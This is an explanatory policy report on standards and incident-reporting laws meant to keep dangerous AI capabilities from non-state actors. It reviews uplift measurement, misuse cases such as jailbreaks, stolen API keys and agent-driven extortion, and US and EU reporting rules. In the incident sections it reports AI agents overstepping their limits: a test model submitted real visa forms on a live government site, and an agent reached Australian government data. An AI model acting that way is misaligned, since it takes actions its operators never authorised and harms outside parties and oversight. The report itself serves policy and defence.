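# Government standards to keep dangerous AI capabilities from non-state actors

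## What is being kept from whom, and what counts as an incident?

A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a government's direction, such as a lone attacker, a criminal gang or a terrorist group. Governments have tried for decades to keep such actors away from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and materials, and they prosecute people who break into computers. General-purpose AI systems now raise a further concern because they can answer expert questions and write and run software, so they might supply the skill that a would-be attacker lacks. One response is to set standards for who may use which AI capability, and to revise them as evidence of misuse comes in. A standard here means a stated requirement or practice, voluntary or legally binding, against which someone can check a developer's conduct.

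### Non-state actors and uplift

A state that wants a weapon can build laboratories, hire trained staff, wait for years and protect the programme with its own laws. A gang or a lone attacker can usually do little of this and must also hide from the police. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial security dialogue, Kyle Chan argues that AI narrows this gap. Small groups without experts may gain abilities that once required a military organisation, and access to frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, costs several hundred dollars. Chan offers scenarios but no actual cases, so the essay does not show how large the risk is.

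Older arms control dealt with physical things, whereas limits on AI have to apply to software that people all over the world use for ordinary work. In the same collection, Zheng Lefeng credits the nuclear regime with holding back non-state actors through tight control of materials, duties on states to police their own firms and citizens, and a shared norm against nuclear terrorism. Michael O'Hanlon points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprint that makes inspection straightforward.

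State and non-state actors are also harder for a provider to tell apart in practice, because it can see an account but not who gives the account holder orders. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation for the US standards institute NIST, includes among its examples of misuse a state actor that runs cyber operations through multiple accounts. A tally of misuse can therefore include both government operatives and criminals, so it is not a reliable count of non-state actors unless someone has checked who was behind each case.

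Standards try to withhold uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools and information they have. Suppose forty people who have never straightened a bicycle wheel each get a bent one. Twenty may use a search engine and repair videos, and the other twenty may use an AI system as well. Nine succeed in the first group and twelve in the second. The uplift is 12/20 − 9/20, or 15 percentage points, rather than 60 per cent, because nine of the twenty people without AI also succeeded. With groups this small, the standard error of the difference is about 16 points, so luck alone could easily have produced this difference.

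Tests for dangerous capabilities often compare people who have AI tools with people who have basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. But search engines now have AI built in, and members of the control group can use a commercial chatbot at home. Either kind of AI use by the control group is likely to reduce the measured uplift.

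The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute for what bad actors could do in the real world, and OpenAI has used it for gains from one model version to the next. The disagreement matters when rules depend on measured uplift. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or narrow access. The same paper observes that many thresholds don't specify whether the people in the comparison already have AI. A new model may give a great deal of uplift to someone who has only a search engine but hardly any to someone who already has last year's free model, so two developers could test the same model honestly and disagree about whether it crosses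 the threshold.

### Five routes to a capability

A non-state actor can get an AI capability in five ways, and what the provider can see depends mostly on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can see and refuse requests. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A safeguard is a measure that stops or detects misuse, such as training a model to refuse, screening requests and answers with a program called a classifier, monitoring, or banning accounts.

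| Route | What the provider can see |
|---|---|
| Using an ordinary account on a hosted model | Requests and answers, though not the user's purpose |
| Defeating a hosted model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak | The same traffic, if monitoring picks out the attempt |
| Downloading an open-weight model | At most the download, and nothing of the later use |
| Stealing restricted weights or a customer's credentials | With stolen weights, perhaps the theft and nothing after it; with stolen credentials, the traffic, under an innocent customer's name |
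| Reproducing the capability in another model | Nothing, unless the copyist trains on answers from the provider's own model |

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The provider can see someone collecting answers in bulk, but not what the resulting model does afterwards. Raunak and Cihon classify distillation into an uncensored model as misuse and model theft as an attack on AI systems, so anyone who wants to know how a restricted capability got out would have to look in both categories.

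The record of misuse is skewed towards hosted models because providers can report accounts they have banned, but cannot report what people do with downloaded models on private computers. The absence of such reports is therefore weak evidence that people do not misuse downloaded models. How far, if at all, standards can control downloaded copies is a separate policy problem.

Even with hosted models, each company sees only its own traffic, and a user refused by one provider can try another. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" when people exploit differences between countries' systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a partial remedy. Its sharing pilot covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information on weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts at unauthorised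 access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements at member firms in its first year, but gives no figures.

### Misuse incidents, control incidents and near misses

A misuse incident is an event in which a person uses, or tries to use, an AI system to cause serious harm. A control incident is an event in which an AI system crosses its operator's limits without anyone telling it to. They differ in where the instruction came from, though the visible damage may look the same.

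A 2026 case shows the difference between a control incident and misuse. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had a model fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy would not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's live site and submitted that instead. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications this way in May and August, and the department processed none of them. This was a control incident because nobody had asked the model to do it. If a fraudster had directed the model to flood the department with false applications to disrupt it, the same traffic could have counted as misuse.

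A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and it can involve either misuse or control. If a safeguard blocks a user who is seriously seeking help with a weapon, that is a near miss for misuse, and also a misuse incident, since an attempt is enough. If an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) finds a way out of its test environment but does not take it, that is a near miss for control. Writers draw the boundaries differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

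They also disagree about what to do with near misses. Hoefer values them because a series of close calls can reveal a recurring weakness, whereas an accident reveals one failure. Frontier Model Forum would leave many of them to voluntary exchange. It argues that broad reporting duties give regulators too many weak signals and make companies warier of sharing early warnings. The Forum represents firms that would have to file the reports, but its point about volume is fair for misuse, where a large provider may refuse many suspicious requests from people who were only curious.

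The US government defines a control incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST published in October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security. The document's ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order tells federal bodies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

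Under the agencies' definition, a control incident requires an agent to take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. In a footnote, the agencies treat actions as instructed if they result from a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, or from a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately built into the model. They therefore don't consider such actions the primary cause of a control incident.

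That choice makes sense for engineers who want to know when an agent departs from its task unprompted. But the resulting reports contain little information about non-state actors, because their involvement excludes an event from the category. It would not count as a control incident if a terrorist persuaded a model to help, or if a gang hijacked a company's agent through planted text.

By late 2026 there were enough control incidents for their number to be misleading. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. The writer's own tally is over 80, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. In some of Anthropic's cases, the test machines had a live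 internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Better containment of test machines would fix this problem, but it would not stop a paying customer with bad intentions.

Control incidents bear on misuse in two indirect ways. First, an agent that breaks into an outside system unprompted has shown a skill that a person might direct on purpose. This is evidence about capability, but not about who wants to use it or whether the released product's safeguards would hold. Second, some precautions against control incidents and misuse overlap. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights, and closing those channels may also make it harder for outsiders to steal the weights.

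Federal guidance on misuse itself is still to come. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned revision of NIST's main incident-response publication, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October 2026, has a wider scope than the agencies' guidance. Hoefer reports that it is also looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and that a senior defence official is designing a process for laboratories to flag them.

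### From an event to a rule on access

Standards differ in what happens to a developer that ignores them. The October guidance is voluntary and carries no penalty. It may still gain force. Frances Green, writing with Ann Parks in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, expects its definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, and its practices to become the benchmark for reasonable conduct. A standard can also be a condition of a licence or contract, and a company that breaks it may lose its permission to operate or its customer. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop wanted stronger contract provisions on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A statute or regulation applies whether or not the developer has signed anything, and some reporting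 duties already take that form.

A government can also restrict access without a standard. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 commentary by a former White House staffer, argues that a nominally voluntary federal testing programme had turned into licensing. The writer says that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be open only to a small set of US companies at the government's request, and that nobody knew what a developer had to do to win approval. This is one critic's reading, but it points to two benefits of having a standard. A developer can find out in advance what will satisfy the government, and an outsider can check whether the government applied the same test to everyone.

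Learning from incidents works only if someone detects an event and reports it to a body that can act, investigators find out why the safeguards failed, a standard changes in light of their findings, and access to the capability changes with it. Ortega's *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would write much of this into law. It defines an incident, then has AI providers notify a government agency, and then involves that agency in amending the providers' safeguards. The familiar model is aviation, where airlines and regulators study near misses as well as crashes and revise safety standards accordingly. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, cited aviation in October 2026 when he suggested an international pilot program for AI incident reports (The Straits Times, *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*).

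After a control incident, investigators can replay the event against the strengthened controls to see whether they would have caught it, as the October guidance recommends. A successful replay proves less when a person caused the incident, because people can respond to a new safeguard by changing tactics or switching to another model.

The last link can take several forms. A provider may strengthen a safeguard for everyone, or adopt tiered access, which gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. A government may instead impose a downstream control, which limits the materials, services or targets that an attacker needs after getting help from a model. O'Hanlon's suggestion to screen people who seek advanced tools for synthesising genetic material is a downstream control, and it can work even when no AI provider saw the earlier request.

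An Australian case shows how slowly news of an incident can reach a government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, the government's benefits and payments agency, and to three other systems. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, says that OpenAI learned of the event in August and told the government only in mid-September. After an urgent review, the government accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider mandatory notification within set times. Because this was a control incident, it is evidence about reporting but not about misuse. The six main obligations that ministers are to consider cover how developers control, assess, report and publish risks, and none specifies which users may have which capabilities.

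## What do recorded incidents show about misuse by non-state actors?

Threat reports from large AI companies describe criminals who used hosted models to break into networks, steal data and demand money. The reports describe far fewer people working on dangerous biology, and those people are scientists at institutions rather than terrorists or lone attackers. A government can therefore draw on real cases when it sets standards against computer crime, but it must rely on experiments and analogies for the weapons it fears most.

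### Cybercrime

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a campaign of theft and extortion by a single cybercriminal, whom the company tracks as GTG-2002. The criminal used Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude did much of the work inside the victims' networks. It looked for weak points, collected passwords, sorted the stolen files and used the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand. The criminal then threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, usually demanding between $75,000 and $500,000.

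The criminal already had some experience, since they had given Claude a written set of preferred methods to follow. But Anthropic thinks one person with such a tool can now have the effect of a whole criminal team. It banned the accounts, started work on a classifier for this kind of activity and passed technical details to partners. Anthropic does not say how it found the campaign. It also does not say whether anyone paid, so the ransom figures can't be used to measure losses.

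OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a smaller case, in which a Russian-speaking operator used several ChatGPT accounts to work on software that steals passwords and takes remote control of a victim's computer. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups because the operator posted evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for those groups. Some requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were for automating routine tasks. The model refused openly malicious requests but helped with ordinary code that the operator probably put to criminal use elsewhere. OpenAI closed the accounts but says it cannot verify what happened outside its platform, so the case does not show whether the software harmed anyone.

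Google's analysts can find AI misuse without seeing anyone's prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on break-ins that the company's Mandiant unit investigates, as well as on activity in Google's own model, Gemini. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published six months earlier, reported malicious programs that use AI to change their behaviour while running.

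A clear criminal case came in May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes a group that used AI to write code exploiting a "zero-day" in a popular system administration tool, meaning a flaw the tool's makers did not yet know about. The group planned a mass attack, though its own mistakes probably interfered. Google told the makers, and a patch followed. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* claims only that the company's discovery "may have prevented" the attack. The case is therefore a misuse incident and, as far as anyone knows, a near miss.

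Google does not believe that the group used Gemini, according to a Fortune item reprinted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. If Google is right, the group used another model, whose provider may never have noticed, and could not have noticed if the group ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

The most detailed cases are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Several of the operators it describes appear to belong to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and from there took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing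 nearly all the work. Their skill was uneven, and one operator who built a large automated system for collecting passwords and other credentials left parts of it exposed on the internet.

In a second case in the report, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, a person who breaks into computers for a political cause, attacked 42 organisations in spring 2026, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them and took about 140,000 records from one, including people's political opinions. The hacktivist then merged the stolen material with older leaks and built a hidden website where anyone could look up people linked to the targeted movement by name, and closing the hacktivist's access to Claude does not protect the people already listed there.

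Anthropic and OpenAI seem to disagree about how much non-state actors gain from AI. OpenAI found no evidence in 2025 that its models had given the malware developer anything beyond what public sources offer. Anthropic wrote a year later that AI gives non-state actors capabilities that only states used to have. Models improved a great deal in that year, which explains part of the difference. The companies also measure different things. OpenAI asked whether the user had gained a new ability, while Anthropic looks at speed, scale and depth, and concedes that none of the operations depended on a wholly new technique. Attackers who work faster and reach more targets can do more harm even if they learn nothing new.

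Neither company compared the criminals it reported on with similar criminals who had no AI, so neither measured uplift. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and no one can say how much of the stolen terabyte was due to Claude. The hacktivist case is better evidence of uplift because one person ran an operation that Anthropic judges would previously have taken a team. Even there, Anthropic infers the uplift from the amount of work done.

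### Cases with a state behind them, or possibly behind them

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which AI agents carried out attacks with little human help. Anthropic suspects that a state sponsored the campaign, so it does not count as misuse by a non-state actor. State-sponsored hackers have a state's money and protection, so their results with a model are a poor guide to what a gang could do with it. A standard that relies on police following up a report will also do little to deter state-sponsored hackers.

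GTG-1002, though a state operation, is still useful evidence of what models can do. Anthropic reports that the same method has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly through free software that directs AI agents through an attack. Capabilities first seen in state operations can therefore reach criminals within months, so a regulator who reads only the non-state cases will learn of them late.

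Other cases are hard to classify as state or non-state. Anthropic describes a long espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted about fifty organisations. They collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. They may have been contractors, or students who hoped to impress an employer. In another case, developers in Russia wrote software for a swarm of armed drones. Anthropic judges that they were freelancers and not a state body, but they claimed to have defence ministry funding, which Anthropic could not verify.

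A third group, in northern Yemen, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic does not say whether the group answers to any authority. These were conventional weapons, so the case falls outside the CBRN record, but it is direct evidence that a small armed programme used a chatbot in place of engineers it lacked.

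Investigators used to treat skill as a clue to who was behind an attack. Anthropic says this clue no longer works, because AI lets a lone operator produce work that looks like a state's. Better models will therefore make non-state incidents harder to count.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

In September 2026, Anthropic published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. As far as it knows, no company had previously published such evidence about its own platform. None of the five cases it presents shows a non-state actor trying to hurt anyone. The users were working scientists, mostly at state-linked institutions or on state-funded projects, who accessed Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

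The users got varying amounts of help. In one case a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that could have made a virus more dangerous. The applicants were civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. In another case a researcher spent weeks planning similar experiments, but the safeguards limited the work to Anthropic's weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical. A third user got a much stronger model to produce a complete grant application in about an hour, on a topic relevant to both medicine and weapons. The last two cases involved toxins that might become either drugs or poisons. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons.

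Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the search was aimed at the most worrying users. This suggests that counting suspicious biology requests as incidents would overstate misuse.

Someone can consult a chatbot without gaining uplift from it. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes to a 2023 briefing for US officials near the White House. He said that a chatbot had told him how to combine ingredients like these into something that could cause a pandemic. Casagrande was an expert who had set out to demonstrate a danger, so his visit was a warning about capability rather than an incident of misuse. It leaves open whether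 a novice could have spotted the errors in a chatbot's advice or done the laboratory work.

Police have reported chatbot use in attacks with conventional explosives. On 1 January 2025 a US special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the city's police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI responded that the model had given him publicly available information and warned him against illegal acts. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. A federal complaint against an alleged accomplice said the bomber had researched explosives with an AI chat application. To establish uplift, investigators would have to know whether the men used the chatbots' answers and whether a search engine would have been just as useful. The soldier may already have known a good deal from his training.

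Neither the seven kinds of harm in Anthropic's September 2026 report nor the case studies in OpenAI's October 2025 report include radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies choose which cases to publish, so this does not show that nobody has tried. The published cases are hard to reconcile with *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which confirmed material uplift for radiological attack plans but for no other CBRN domain. Without more data, neither the cases nor the experiment can be used to correct the other.

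### What the databases count

Four kinds of source could supply a regulator with numbers, but they count different things. Reports from AI providers contain case studies that the providers selected. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, groups news stories and other public reports into events in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in news coverage. Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), a database from terrorism researchers at the University of Maryland, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) events since 1990, ranging from plots and attempts to obtain materials to attacks.

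| Source | What one entry is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider threat reports | A case that the company detected and chose to publish | Undetected misuse, downloaded models, cases kept private |
| AI Incident Database | A harmful or nearly harmful event in public reports | Anything that never became public, and often the attacker's identity |
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard that software finds in the news | The same, plus events that the software misreads |
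| POICN | A non-state actor's pursuit or use of CBRN weapons, in open sources | Secret plots, and for most of its period any possible role for chatbots |

POICN is the only one of the four that selects for non-state actors. A regulator can use it to see how often such people have pursued these weapons and how far they got. But most of its events happened before chatbots were available, so it provides a baseline for detecting change, not an estimate of AI misuse. The two AI databases cover AI harms of every kind, including wrongful arrests, faulty products and break-ins by a laboratory's own test agents, so a user has to pick out deliberate misuse by hand.

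Totals from these sources cannot be added together, because they cover different kinds of misuse and some cases appear more than once. OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, but that figure covers state propaganda and scams as well as hacking. The networks it has banned since then include a Cambodian romance scam aimed at young men in Indonesia, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI also found that a propaganda operation exposed by Anthropic was the work of an actor OpenAI had banned the year before, so both companies' reports include the same actor. News coverage can also lead to double counting. The Japan Times (2025) reported the extortion of 17 organisations, but its figures came from Anthropic's report, so a database that lists the article as a second source adds no new evidence.

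Changes in the number of public cases over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a company's models in a year. The company detects 20 per cent of them and publishes 5 per cent of the cases it detects, which makes 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 10 public cases. If it doubles its detection rate the next year and nothing else changes, the public will see 20 cases and may conclude that misuse has doubled. Outsiders don't know the detection rate or the publication rate for any real company.

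The companies also differ in whether they publish misuse reports. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, lists regular reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. It lists one from Google, from January 2025, though Google has published several more since. Meta reported on abuse of its social networks but not of its frontier models, and the institute found no commitment from xAI to publish misuse reports. Chinese developers are legally required to report some kinds of misuse to the authorities, but the public does not see those reports. The public record is therefore fullest for the companies that look hardest for misuse and publish the most about it. It would be a mistake to penalise them for this, or to treat a lack of reports from other companies as evidence of safety.

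Even within one company, some offenders are easier to detect than others. Anthropic observes that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, while skilled ones make their requests look like legitimate work. It also says that it publishes the most notable and novel cases it has found, rather than typical ones. Its published cases therefore leave out both routine misuse and the best-hidden operations.

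The record also depends on what companies and governments look for. Hersman and Nelson argue that safety work has fixated on a lone attacker with a pandemic virus and neglected chemical weapons, explosives and organised terrorist groups. If they are right, any shortage of recorded chemical cases may be partly because few people are looking for them. They add that governments hold classified intelligence on plots, while companies hold the data on suspicious users. An intelligence service may know of a plotter whose account no company reviewer has flagged, and neither side would learn of the connection from public sources.

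### Questions about access

The recorded incidents are most useful for showing how people get around limits on access. In the cases Anthropic published in 2026, several attackers used stolen API keys (the codes that let a customer's software call a model) instead of their own accounts. The French-speaking hacktivist relied entirely on such keys for a month-long campaign. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic stresses that the keys came from its customers' systems and that nobody broke into its own. But carefully checking a customer's identity does little good if a thief is using the customer's key. A standard for tiered access would have to cover how customers protect their credentials and how quickly providers notice unusual use, as well as who may sign up.

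A Russian-speaking extortionist, GTG-50020, attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. The same person had earlier stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought at least $1.5 million for it. The extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all of them failed. These failures are encouraging, but the report would not include a successful attempt that nobody noticed. The case shows that criminals now consider early access to a model worth stealing, and that contractors and evaluators with such access are targets.

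Bans may slow people down only briefly. In the biology case that began with a blocked grant application, the operator of the platform behind the request returned within days of Anthropic's bans and used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

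The published cases do not show whether holding back the most capable models helps. Except for one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class. Stronger safeguards and tighter access may have kept criminals away. Criminals may also have found ordinary models good enough, in which case restricting the strongest ones would have protected few of the recorded victims. Or some misuse of the strongest models may have escaped detection.

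Recorded incidents reveal even less about the questions that matter most for CBRN. They can't be used to work out the share of users who mean harm, because no provider publishes a count of attempts with a known detection rate. They also can't show whether a novice would get further towards such a weapon with a chatbot than with a search engine, since that takes a controlled comparison. Even for cybercrime, nobody has measured how many of the thefts a given restriction would have prevented. Researchers would need to know what the same criminals did after losing access, which the companies can't see.

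## Which incidents must be reported to governments today?

The public record of misuse is limited partly because companies decide for themselves what to publish. Reporting laws could change this, but those enacted by late 2026 cover few of the incidents from which a government could learn about misuse. In the United States, three states share a definition of a reportable incident that mostly requires deaths, injuries or enormous losses, and the federal government imposes no general duty to report. The European Union's AI Act covers more incidents, though lawyers disagree about how many more. None of these laws normally requires a company to tell anyone when it bans a user who kept asking for help with a weapon.

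### The state laws

California passed SB 53, the first US law on frontier AI safety, in September 2025, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill the year before. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

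All three laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and such a developer must report any "critical safety incident". California's wording, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, reappears almost unchanged in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers four kinds of event:

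- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm;
- a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

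A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

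These laws leave out much misuse. The weapons provision covers a person who gets expert help from a model, but an attack that injured 30 people would not meet the threshold, nor would a weapon that police seized before anyone released it. The cyberattack provision excludes most criminals, because a gang that picks the victims and sets the ransom is overseeing the model. The laws also exclude risks from information that anyone can find in much the same form without an AI model. OpenAI said its model had supplied publicly available information in the Las Vegas bombing, and a developer could say the same about many future attacks.

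Only the fourth kind of event can be reportable before anyone has been harmed, and it concerns control of the model, requiring that the model deceived its developer. A jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into helping, therefore does not qualify, however dangerous the answer. The state laws have no equivalent provision for reporting misuse before it causes harm.

The table compares the state laws with the EU's Article 55.

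| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| What to report | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | "Serious incident", defined by four kinds of harm |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
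| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

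The three states also require faster reporting when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Read literally, this duty applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer that notices a user close to finishing a weapon may therefore have no duty under these laws to call the police, though it is free to do so.

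The state penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no fine under these laws if they don't. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company it can fine.

The states require developers to report only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers do not have to report which safeguard failed, how they noticed the incident, or what the user obtained, though someone writing a standard on access would want these facts most. New York's office can add requirements by regulation, including requirements to provide information after an incident.

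The reports are exempt from public-records laws. Each state will publish a yearly summary without company names, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The definition of a reportable incident is so narrow that California's first count could easily be zero, even if companies in the state had blocked thousands of dangerous requests.

Employees may be a better source of early warnings. California protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they tell the Attorney General that such a risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public safety, even if no incident has occurred. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but its emergency office may choose not to review those reports.

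### The European definition

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

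The European definition covers misuse better than the American one because it has no minimum of 50 victims and does not depend on whether a human was directing the model. If a terrorist killed one person with a model's help, the provider might well have to report it in Europe, but the US state laws would probably not apply.

Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for the other kinds of serious harm. The code counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, although the Act's definition of a serious incident mentions neither weight theft nor cybersecurity breaches.

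The Commission has also issued guidance that includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but this guidance is not binding (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). A company that has not signed the code can therefore argue that it must report an incident only when one of the four listed harms has occurred.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a gang uses a hosted model to break into twelve retailers, some in Europe, and extorts $3 million by threatening to publish customers' data. In a second case, a provider bans a user who repeatedly asked for help with a chemical weapon, and no harm follows. In a third, thieves copy the weights of a restricted model but have not yet used them. Assume all the models are large enough for the laws to apply and that the New York and Illinois laws have taken effect.

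| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Gang extorts retailers | No report due under any of the three. The loss is far below $1 billion, and the gang is directing the model. | Possibly. The thefts may amount to serious harm to property or a breach of data-protection rights, but the provider could deny that its model led to them. |
| User banned, no harm | No report due under any of the three. Nobody has suffered harm, and the model has not deceived its developer. | No. The requests have led to none of the listed harms. |
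| Weights stolen, not yet used | No report due under any of the three. Theft counts only if death or bodily injury results. | Unclear under the Act, unless the theft itself is serious harm to property. A signatory to the code should report within five days. |

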